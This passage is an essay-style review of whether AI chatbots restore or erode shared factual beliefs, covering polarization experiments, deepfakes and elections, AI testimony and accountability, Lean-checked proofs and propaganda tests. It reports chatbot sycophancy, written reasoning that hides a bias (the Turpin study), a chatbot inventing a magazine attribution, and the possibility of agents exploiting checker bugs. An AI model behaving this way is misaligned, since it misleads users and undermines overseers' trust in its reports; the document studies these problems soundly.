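| 3 and 7, leaning towards each user | 2.2 and 7.8 | 5.6 |
| 2 and 8, agreeing with each user | 2 and 8 | 6.0 |
| 1 and 9, more extreme than each user | 1.8 and 8.2 | 6.4 |

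The gap shrinks unless the chatbot agrees with its users completely or takes a more extreme position than theirs. A simulation of this kind is therefore useful for measuring where the chatbots' answers lie and how far they shift towards the user's view. It cannot show that people move towards those answers, because the formula assumes that they do.

Rosen-Birch's other complaint is that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy. The table suggests that mild sycophancy would weaken convergence without reversing it. But the formula tracks only a user's position, and flattery could also make her more certain of it and less willing to listen to anyone else. The effect may also build up over time. Vox notes that chatbots often come to share a user's perspective over long conversations, despite companies' efforts to prevent this. Matthews says that sycophancy gives him the most pause, although he suspects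 that serious cases involve a minority of users who have given the chatbot a lot of context.

UnHerd published Hanania's defence of the wider thesis three days after this criticism, but he does not discuss the simulation.

### Conversations with real people

Experiments with human participants partly support the optimists. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), 1,035 people talked with chatbots that argued against their most polarised political views, and their positions on those issues became less polarised. Brady and Finkel accept results of this kind but point out that the researchers built the chatbots to challenge people. A company that wants its users to come back has reason to build chatbots that don't challenge them.

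*DeliberationBench* (2026) tests Matthews's idea more directly by comparing six models with one another and with deliberative polls, events at which ordinary citizens discuss policy together. About 44 per cent of the people who talked with a model said it had changed their views. Across 12 topics, the models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views, much as Matthews would predict. The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the researchers found no evidence that the models did.

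These two findings are compatible. If a chatbot moves both parties the same distance in the same direction, their views change but the gap between them stays the same. This cannot happen under the 80/20 formula, because the person who starts further from the chatbot's answer always moves more. However, both the formula and the experiment concern attitudes to policy, and people may respond differently to factual questions, such as whether crime rose last year.

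People also use chatbots to write, which may instead reduce common ground. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compared comments on an online platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Comments by liberal users became more liberal and those by conservatives more conservative. The change was concentrated among people who posted less often, whose comments also showed the clearest signs of AI assistance. More active users showed little such change and became less hostile. The study does not show what people believed, since someone who asks a chatbot to sharpen her argument may not hold it any more firmly, but other users still read the sharper version.

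The Argument concedes that people can have a chatbot make the strongest case for almost anything, but replies that control over production is still centralised because a few companies decide what the models will and won't write. That is true, but two neighbours don't gain common ground when each has a chatbot make the best case for their own side.

### The centre, the experts and the truth

Burn-Murdoch's conclusion treats movement towards the political centre and movement towards expert opinion as the same thing, but expert opinion can be far from the centre. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,414 Americans about six economic beliefs that orthodox academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves and that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. They found that 93 per cent held at least one of these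 beliefs. A chatbot that persuaded these people of the economists' view could well move them further from their neighbours' views.

A position is not more likely to be right because it is in the centre. If Ruth believes that crime rose by 10 per cent and Owen that it fell by 10 per cent, the midpoint is correct only by luck. Experts are more likely to be right, for the reasons Hardwig and Goldman gave, and on most questions a layperson who moves towards their view will move towards the truth. On the remaining questions, the experts are mistaken and everyone has just become more confident in them.

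Matthews himself says that television is a discouraging precedent. The networks relied overwhelmingly on politicians, diplomats and other official sources, so everyone important seemed to hold much the same views. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later Smith could have said the same things on air without trouble. Vox says more bluntly that this shared reality helped the government wage a barbaric war based on lies. The historian Stephen Mihm, who likens chatbots to the CBS newsreader Walter Cronkite, warns in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (2026) that they too have a built-in bias towards conventional wisdom.

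The news site Hvylya reports that Williams sees chatbots as a commercial version of the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts for a public unable to gather them itself. Williams acknowledges that expert opinion is often biased or wrong, and that a society may lose some variety of thought by relying on it.

In *Power to the laypeople!* (2026), the economist Lionel Page thinks AI will make experts easier to challenge. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a COVID-19 treatment and answered critics by citing his own credentials. Raoult's first study did not randomly assign patients to treatment, and its analysis left out several treated patients who did badly. His second, of 80 patients, had no control group. Few laypeople could have spotted these flaws in 2020. Today anyone can ask a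 chatbot about the drug and get a plain account of the evidence.

Page's example shows that a chatbot can protect people from one expert who disagrees with the rest. Other scientists had already found the faults in Raoult's work, so the chatbot could draw on their criticism. When a whole field is wrong, there may be little criticism to pass on, and what there is will come from people who look like cranks. A chatbot that searches the web could spread a correction as quickly as it spread the error, but somebody has to make the correction first and get people to consider it. Much then depends on whether chatbots report serious dissent along with the majority view, which the few companies that run them will decide. Roper doubts that the companies' owners have any interest in challenging the powerful.

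### When people reject the referee

A chatbot that agrees with experts will sometimes contradict a political party, and the party may attack it in response. President Trump has called AI "woke" and issued an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while prominent Democrats have complained that models absorb the prejudices in their training data. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested the effects of such attacks. In their main experiment, 2,144 people who held one of the six economic beliefs had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Some first read a warning that its training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a leading politician from that party.

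Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, or 28 per cent less. The share of people who reversed their view dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent. Those who had read the warning wrote and argued more, and afterwards they were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

Most of the effect survived, which is encouraging for Williams. But the warning was a single short message, and the experiment put everyone into the conversation whether or not they would have chosen it. A voter who hears the accusation every week may never ask a chatbot. Hanania expects that people who rely on a chatbot for medical questions and holiday plans will not easily stop trusting it on politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that such trust protects chatbots from the accusation, since the warning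 worked about as well on people who trusted AI to give reliable information as on people who did not. If only one party's supporters came to distrust chatbots, accurate answers could widen the gap between the parties by moving only the other side towards the experts.

Designers could try to keep everyone's trust by having chatbots present several viewpoints. PsyPost describes research in which people who believe conspiracy theories tended to trust news chatbots that did this. But Dubey, one of the researchers, warned that this balance can give fringe claims the same weight as the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change. Such a chatbot may keep both sides' trust by no longer telling them what experts have found.

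## The case that AI changes little

Those who argue for erosion and those who argue for restoration both assume that people's factual beliefs depend heavily on where they get their information. Sceptics think that political identity, interests and distrust matter more, and that these divided people long before AI. Someone who believes that the police department manipulates its figures will reject them in a chatbot's answer as readily as in a newspaper.

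*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) makes this case most fully, writing about elections, where researchers have looked hardest for effects of AI. It cites a study in which repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

The sceptical case rests on three points. Most people have little desire for false claims that suit their views, and those who do want them have never had trouble finding them. Few people get much of their news from chatbots. Earlier alarms about new media, from radio to Photoshop, proved exaggerated.

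### Demand for falsehoods

Simon and Altay had already made a shorter version of the argument with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier in *Misinformation reloaded* (2023). They were responding to warnings that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader, and they expected modest effects at best.

Extra misinformation matters only if people see it, and their attention is limited. False stories were already free and abundant in 2023, yet the average internet user read very few of them. A small, very active group read most of them, and its members differed from other people mainly in seeking them out. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that people's experience of their institutions matters more than the supply of such theories.

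More convincing fakes would not change much either, because an old photograph with a false caption is usually enough to mislead people. AI can also improve reliable reporting, which people read far more often than misleading stories. Suppose that 5 of every 100 stories people read are misleading. If AI leads them to believe one more of every 100 reliable stories, it would have to lead them to believe 19 more of every 100 misleading ones to cancel the gain. If only 1 story in 100 is misleading, that figure rises to 99. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that the effect on misleading stories would have to be 20 to 100 times as large as the effect on reliable ones.

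AI makes it cheaper to tailor a message to each voter but not to get the voter to read it. Political messages also persuade very few people. Simon and Altay cite Kalla and Broockman (2017), who combined 40 field experiments, added nine of their own, and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

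The same reasoning counts against the optimists. Chatbots have changed minds in experiments, but researchers paid the participants to talk to them. Wikipedia has offered everyone free answers for years, yet many conspiracy theorists dismiss it as politically biased, and Simon and Altay expect them to treat chatbots the same way.

However, much of this evidence concerns votes and attitudes to politicians, while Ruth and Owen disagree about a fact. Simon and Altay themselves note that fact-checks reliably correct mistaken beliefs but hardly change how people feel about a candidate. A chatbot could therefore settle or prolong many factual disputes without changing any votes, and a study of votes would not detect the effect.

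The argument from demand also applies to some people more than others. Someone who wants to hear that an election was stolen can hear it without AI. But Owen may simply want to know whether crime has come down, and will probably accept the answer he gets. The sceptics reply that friends and relatives have always told people things that are wrong, without much effect on their politics, and that only about 7 per cent of people used chatbots for news in 2025. The comparison with friends is only partly reassuring, because a popular chatbot could repeat the same mistake to millions of people, while friends' mistakes vary.

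### The alarm over deepfakes

Deepfakes are video or audio recordings fabricated with machine learning. They are a useful test of the sceptics' reasoning, even though they are not AI intermediaries, because people became alarmed about them in about 2018 and there has been time to see what followed.

The most careful argument for alarm is Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). Rini holds that recordings keep testimony honest in two ways. Sometimes they expose a lie. Richard Nixon denied his part in the Watergate cover-up for months, until he had to hand over a tape from his office on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. More often, people who describe a public event are careful because they know a stranger may have recorded it. This gives listeners some reason to trust even speakers they know nothing about.

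Rini worries more that people will stop believing genuine recordings than that they will believe deepfakes. After enough public quarrels over whether a recording is real, no recording will settle a dispute. A politician caught on video can call it a fake, and speakers who know they have this excuse have less reason to tell the truth. Watching a recording is now a little like seeing the event for oneself. Rini fears that recordings will become more like paintings, which are only as reliable as the people who make them.

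Something like this happened in Gabon in late 2018. President Ali Bongo had suffered a stroke and had been out of public view for months when he appeared in a video that some opponents called machine-made. The video was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

One objection is that people still trust photographs after decades of Photoshop. Rini replies that people have been able to check photographs against video. When a picture of Joe Biden apparently nibbling his wife's finger circulated in 2019, a journalist looked for the video. There is no similar way to check video itself. Machine learning can also fake corroboration, and two videos of an event from different angles prove much less if anyone can make a matching pair overnight. In 2016, after Trump's campaign denied that his campaign manager had grabbed a reporter, other reporters found two such videos that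 showed him doing it.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that trust in recordings has always rested on social practices. People trust a thermometer because those who make and maintain it follow certain rules, and they trust recordings for a similar reason. Even if viewers don't depend on one particular camera operator, they depend on a large group of people who mostly follow the rules and punish those who don't. Deceptive deepfakes break these rules, as misleading edits and false captions did before them. They make recordings somewhat less reliable, but don't turn them into a different kind of evidence.

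Habgood-Coote supports this with a history of faked photographs. William Mumler made "spirit photographs" by exposing a plate more than once, and after his trial in 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could ever trust a photograph again. Two years later, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert put the heads of Paris Communards on actors' bodies and sold the results as scenes of Communard atrocities. The editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that "everybody 'fakes'". News photographs became more trustworthy in the following decades, when photographers made honesty part of their professional identity and "faker" became an insult.

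Habgood-Coote's explanation of why people trust recordings is more convincing than Rini's, but it does not show that the trust is safe. The reform of news photography took decades, and it worked on people with professional reputations to lose, which people posting anonymously do not have. Rini also points out that even if people should never have relied so heavily on recordings, nobody alive has practice in doing without them. One of Habgood-Coote's supporting points is also out of date. The paper describes the deepfakes of 2022 as clumsy, including one of Volodymyr Zelensky with his head off-centre on his neck, but fakes are now far better.

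The point about social practices does not depend on how good the fakes are. Simon and Altay observe that people give more weight to a poor video from an old phone if the BBC shares it than to a sharp one from an ordinary user, because they trust the BBC to have checked it. That is a good reason not to panic, as long as organisations like the BBC can still check what they share and people still believe them.

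### What happened in the elections

Before the elections of 2024, the European commissioner Věra Jourová compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb, as Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports. Simon and Altay gathered the counts that researchers, fact-checkers and the social media company Meta later published:

| Place | What they counted | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
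| Bangladesh | Items that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers examined | Under 1% |

The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. It found no evidence that these cases meaningfully affected the results.

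Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election is the hardest case for sceptics. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip spread in which the pro-European candidate seemed to be involved in electoral fraud. The pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay agree with researchers who attribute the result to existing distrust of institutions and pro-Russian feeling. They may well be right, but nobody has measured the clip's effect.

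These counts measure how common AI fakes were among the material that people noticed, so they leave out any that nobody spotted. A rare fake can also matter if it arrives at the right moment. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. They argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. By that standard, the 2023 prediction held up well.

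There is little direct evidence for Rini's fear. In a small German experiment, people who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after learning that the content was fake. There is also limited evidence that politicians can benefit from dismissing real recordings as fake. But they don't need deepfakes to try this. By November 2017, a month before deepfakes became widely known, Trump was already questioning whether the "Access Hollywood" tape, on which he boasts about groping women, was authentic.

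The American midterms of 2026 were a harder test, because the tools had improved and campaigns used them far more. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, had warned that the lack of catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October researchers had identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. These figures show how fast the practice spread but not whether it worked, and the experiments on political advertising give reason to doubt that spending on advertisements persuades voters.

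The Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot about rigged voting machines will therefore probably get a sound answer, but may not if they ask whether a shocking clip is real.

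### What would change a sceptic's mind

Of the three arguments that AI changes little, the one from low use is weakening fastest. In a survey that Xinhua cites, one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Only 1 per cent called AI their most credible source of election information, but that doesn't show that few people use it. People often take a quick answer from a source they wouldn't rank first, and a search engine may show them an AI summary whether or not they wanted one.

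Studies of single elections also cover too short a period to detect slow damage. Imagine that a city's newspaper gradually loses readers to chatbots and after eight years stops paying a reporter to examine the police department's figures. Researchers might study every election in those years without finding a single voter misled by AI. But by then an error in the figures could go unnoticed, and Ruth and Owen would no longer have a reporter they could both rely on to find it.

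This objection is especially awkward for sceptics because their argument depends on such institutions. Simon, Altay and Mercier credit journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals with keeping misinformation rare in wealthy democracies. Simon and Altay accept that chatbots could crowd out authoritative sources or weaken them financially, though they say nobody has yet shown this happening. Societies adapted to faked photographs partly because alarmed people changed the rules, so past panics offer limited reassurance. Simon and Altay allow that the recent alarm over AI may also have done some good.

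They list open questions for researchers, including whether chatbots replace other media and whether realistic fakes reduce trust in information sources. Several findings would count heavily against the sceptical view. One would be that people who take up chatbots later abandon newspapers and official sources, instead of using them alongside AI. Another would be a randomised trial in which getting news through a chatbot for a year or more substantially changed what supporters of both parties believed about checkable facts. That would mean political identity matters less than sceptics think.

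Rini's fear has to be tested differently. A politician's supporters have always been willing to believe that a damaging tape is fake, so their denials prove little. It would be much more worrying if neutral voters began to believe politicians who called genuine recordings fake, even after news organisations those voters trust had verified the recordings.

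## Whether an AI's answer can be held to account

A reader who doubts a figure in a newspaper can write to the editor, who can ask the reporter where it came from. When a chatbot gives Ruth a wrong burglary figure, it is less clear who she should write to. Those who expect erosion see this as a serious loss, while those who expect AI to restore common ground care mainly about whether its answers are accurate. Sceptics expect people to go on judging a claim by the organisation it comes from, but an AI company does not vouch for each answer as the BBC does for a video it has checked.

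### Vouching for a claim and being right about it

Philosophers disagree about what a speaker contributes when she tells someone something. On the assurance view, which Richard Moran developed, she takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, much as someone who makes a promise takes responsibility for keeping it. This gives the hearer a reason to believe her that a mere sign of the truth would not, and a right to complain to her if she was wrong. A man who talks in his sleep may reveal where he hid money, but he has not told anyone, so nobody can accuse him of breaking his word if what he says is wrong.

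On the reliability view, a source need only track the truth, so a listener could justifiably believe the sleeper's mumblings if they were nearly always right. Marchal and colleagues take this view of AI systems.

An accurate chatbot satisfies the reliability view, but it is hard to see how it could satisfy the assurance view, since it has nothing of its own to lose by being wrong. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances, but that none of the main accounts of ordinary testimony justifies a belief based only on the model's output. DuVall considers whether the motives of the companies that own the models might explain this.

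### Testimony, instrument reading or neither

*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) argues that an AI's answer is neither testimony nor an instrument reading. A driver who checks her fuel gauge relies on the petrol causing the needle to move, and on her experience that the gauge is usually right. Philosophical accounts of instruments therefore cover how to assess the device and the driver's eyesight. They are little help with an AI's paragraph about car theft, because people need to assess what its sentences claim.

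Testimony doesn't fit either, because most philosophers think only persons can testify. A testifier must intend to communicate, bear responsibility for what she asserts, and be someone others can trust. Elizabeth Fricker therefore classifies automated railway station announcements as fake testimony. Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs that come from a nonhuman source but are conveyed in ordinary sentences.

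Others would call the answers testimony. Green, whose argument Freiman discusses, points out that a belief from a machine can have the same content and standing as one from a person, and that the hearer forms it in the same way without noticing a difference. Freiman replies that this would credit machines with intentions and responsibilities they lack. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also defends AI testimony and considers Freiman's halfway category of "quasi-testimony" unnecessary, but accepts that AI testimony needs a framework of norms. Green's argument is persuasive about what happens in the hearer's mind, but accountability concerns what she can do afterwards, which depends greatly on whether a person or a machine gave her the answer.

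Freiman rejects the further suggestion that a chatbot's answer is the collective testimony of everyone whose writing it learned from. Freiman argues that those writers never intended to tell the user anything, and that treating the answer as their testimony would shield the engineers and companies who built the system from blame. If a chatbot gets the burglary figure wrong, Ruth gains nothing by blaming the people whose old posts it learned from.

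Bell doubts that new categories help much, and thinks they can exclude cases that matter. Freiman's later definition of "AI-testimony", for example, requires that no human be directly involved in producing the output. Bell imagines a student who has several chatbots write an essay on the Soviet collapse, then picks one and hands it in. Her professor recognizes the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media. The definition may not cover this essay because the student chose it, yet journalists and politicians can pass on AI text the same way.

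Bell proposes treating an AI as if it were a human testifier, except where the two differ in a way that matters to the question. A layperson choosing between two AI systems can ask about their track records and biases, as Goldman advised her to do with experts, because these bear on accuracy in both cases. Bell also lists things that AI systems lack, including sincerity, exposure to the consequences of a mistake, and the capacity to be a fitting target of resentment. These have little bearing on which system is more likely to be right, but they are central to holding someone responsible. Under Bell's rule, an AI therefore can't be treated as a human testifier when the question is whom to blame.

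Suppose a chatbot has told Owen that burglaries halved last year, and Ruth thinks this is wrong. What the neighbours can do about it depends on which account they accept:

| Account of the answer | Whom they can question | Whom they can blame | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument reading | Nobody, but they can test the chatbot on questions with known answers | The company, if the system is faulty | The company, by repairing the system |
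| Testimony | The chatbot | In name, the chatbot | The chatbot, though perhaps only in Owen's conversation |
| Technology-based belief | The people who built the system | The engineers and the company | The company |
| Modelled on testimony | The chatbot, as if it were an expert | No guidance | No guidance |

Owen can question the chatbot at any hour, so treating its answer as testimony seems to give the neighbours the most recourse. But if he challenges the figure, a sycophantic chatbot may apologise and offer another, whether or not the first was wrong. Other people who received the first figure will not hear about the change.

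### Trust and reliance

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will work. Trusting someone involves more, because a person who fails those who trust her lets them down. The philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been late, but he would not have betrayed them. Many philosophers think that only people can be trusted in this fuller sense, and Bell considers it imprecise to complain that an AI system "let down our trust".

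People can rely on a source to settle a dispute without trusting it to be honest, as long as both sides can test it. When two runners finish together, both accept the photograph from the finish-line camera because officials set the camera up under rules both runners agreed to, and because a runner with doubts can ask to see the picture. If the two sides can't test a source, they need someone to vouch for it, preferably someone who would suffer for vouching falsely.

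Ruth and Owen may come to agree just by relying on the same accurate chatbot. Trust matters when one of them has lost the argument and still doubts the answer. A candidate who suspects a miscount can ask who counted the ballots and question those people under oath. Ruth needs something comparable if she is to accept an answer she dislikes, but she doesn't have to trust the chatbot itself. She might instead trust the company's staff, the police department's statisticians, or outsiders who have tested the system.

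### Whether the company or the source can answer instead

A company can be held responsible for what its chatbot says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger had lost money and could show the tribunal what the chatbot had told him. Owen has been misinformed about burglary, but he has lost nothing for which a court would compensate him.

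The company is also accountable more for the system than for any single claim. An editor can explain why her paper printed a figure, but nobody at the AI company decided to say that burglaries had halved, and the company may learn of the answer only if someone complains. It can then make such mistakes less common, but that doesn't tell Ruth and Owen who is right this time.

People may also hesitate to take an AI's word because the company behind it is under economic pressure. Freiman recalls the historian Steven Shapin's account of seventeenth-century English science, in which a gentleman's word carried more weight than a merchant's because the gentleman was free of such pressure.

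Marchal and colleagues suggest public logs of significant model updates and retractions of demonstrably false outputs. A company that keeps its users' conversations could notify everyone who received a wrong figure, which no newspaper can do with its readers. But someone would first have to show, with evidence from outside the system, that the figure was wrong.

The other reply is that whoever published the cited source can be held to account. The police department is responsible for its table and a newspaper for its article, so the neighbours can complain to them. This works if the chatbot names a source, which Grok does not always do in its verdicts on X, and if the source supports the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot has misread the table, the police have done nothing wrong, though readers who never open the link may blame them. And if the chatbot combines three articles into a conclusion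 that appears in none of them, no publisher is responsible for that conclusion.

### Audit trails

Marchal and colleagues want AI systems' answers to be open to challenge. On request, a system should explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it vetted its sources, and how much weight it gave conflicting evidence. It should also state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. They compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper. When AI systems consult one another, logs would record each query and reply, and a third system could examine the logs if two disagreed.

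For the claim about burglaries, the trail might include the police table used, the totals for both years, and a note that the claim would fail if a household survey showed a rise. Ruth could then object to a particular step. Such a trail would also help people who act on AI answers. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, warns that if nobody can explain how a system arrived at its output, people who act on it do not know the reasons for what they are doing and find it harder to act responsibly. A council that moves police patrols on a chatbot's advice, for example, should be able to give residents a better reason than the advice itself.

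The obvious candidate for such a trail is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Marchal and colleagues concede that this reasoning may be a plausible story made up to fit the answer, not a record of how the model reached it. Turpin and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and gave reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but Marchal and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2026. Researchers are learning to inspect a model's internal computations directly, though these methods may not work on the largest systems.

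To find out whether burglaries halved, Ruth can check the table, so it doesn't matter whether the written reasoning matches the model's actual workings. A barrister's argument can be sound even though she knew which side she was on before she thought of it. But if Ruth suspects that the chatbot slanted its answer to please Owen, the written reasoning won't settle the matter, because the model can leave the slant out. Audit trails make false statements easier to find than omissions. If the trail leaves out the fact that many victims have stopped reporting break-ins, nothing in it will prompt Ruth to ask about them.

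Marchal and colleagues also note that users may ignore long explanations, or trust a system more just because it offers an explanation. This would be tolerable if a few persistent people checked the answers for everyone, as they do with newspapers, but they would need to see the same ones as everyone else. Using another AI system as a judge does not solve the problem either, because the losing side can dispute its verdict too.

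### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Formal proofs give mathematicians a kind of audit trail that works. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that a computer usually does the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing them. Every proof must pass a check by a small central program called the kernel, so nobody needs to trust whoever or whatever wrote everything outside the kernel.

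On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, and he published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, there was no paper for humans to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of standard mathematics, certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

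1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

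Outside mathematicians ran their own checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. He published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the work. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker went through the whole exported proof in about 28 minutes, whereas Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude towards it.

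Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but anyone who doubted that the checks were independent could repeat them without it. A mathematician who suspected Anthropic of cheating needed to find only one bad step, and doing so would have made them famous.

### What mathematicians still take on trust

Someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers. A statement can also be correct but not the one readers expect. OpenAI had recently released hundreds of mathematics papers, and for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the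 paper's main result at all. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only the word "Lean" could easily assume so.

The checkers can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a programming mistake. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura, who created Lean, explains that a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it because of a different mistake. The developers produced a fix one hour after receiving the report.

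The logician Lawrence Paulson drew a pessimistic lesson from this in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026). He compared a second checker to a spare car that is towed everywhere and won't start when needed, and said he knew of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that a deliberate search had found further mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used those mistakes to publish a false theorem, but the result shows that a second checker can catch errors the first one misses.

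Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof, supervised by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. As de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, users must still assume that set theory is consistent. They must also assume that the software running the checker works properly, though a version of the checker in another programming language guards against faults in that software. With good checkers, users don't have to trust AI agents not to exploit bugs in Lean, though Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try to do so unless someone told it to.

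Most mathematicians also depend on colleagues to run the checks. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on an earlier Anthropic proof of 13 million lines, and he could check it only after the company gave him temporary access to a much larger machine. So Hardwig's epistemic dependence remains, but mathematicians now depend on dozens of people who ran the same check and got the same result. None of these people had to understand the proof, and explaining its ideas will take much longer than checking it did.

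### Why a news report is different

Mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis states long before Claude proved it, and they needed that agreement to check the proof. Ruth and Owen haven't agreed on what "crime rose last year" means, since it could refer to recorded offences or to all offences. They could settle this by choosing a definition, but they would still have to check the claim.

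Everything needed to check the proof is in Alpöge's files, but the evidence for a crime figure is spread across the city, in broken car windows and in people's memories, whether or not they called the police. A checker reading an entire news report could not find out that an officer had misclassified a burglary. Lean also has exact rules for whether one step follows from another, whereas there is no universally accepted rule for how much weight to give a household survey against police figures.

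Computers can still check parts of the report, such as whether a percentage follows from the figures in the table. The signed provenance records that Marchal and colleagues recommend could show that the police department published the table and that nobody has altered it since. But the department can sign an inaccurate table, so someone has to question the people who compiled it to find out whether the figures are right.

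## Whether AI answers are accurate and the same for everyone

Outsiders can ask a chatbot news questions with known answers and publish the results, though nobody can check its answers as completely as Lean checks a proof. Such tests are the closest thing a chatbot has to an expert's track record. Besides a good average score, Ruth and Owen need to know whether a chatbot that is right for one of them will tell the other the same thing.

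### False stories spread by governments

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event had happened, and a leading question that assumed it had. In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to the six chatbots most used in the United States and to four search engines.

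One false story, from Kremlin-aligned outlets, blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot corrected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion.

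NPR used a more lenient standard to compare the chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed only if it did nothing to challenge the falsehood, and a search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them, although they debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, while those in Microsoft's Bing usually did not.

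A lenient standard makes both tools look better than a hurried reader would find them. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that no official confirmation could be found. A search page with one good link among several bad ones would also have passed, even if nobody clicked on the good one.

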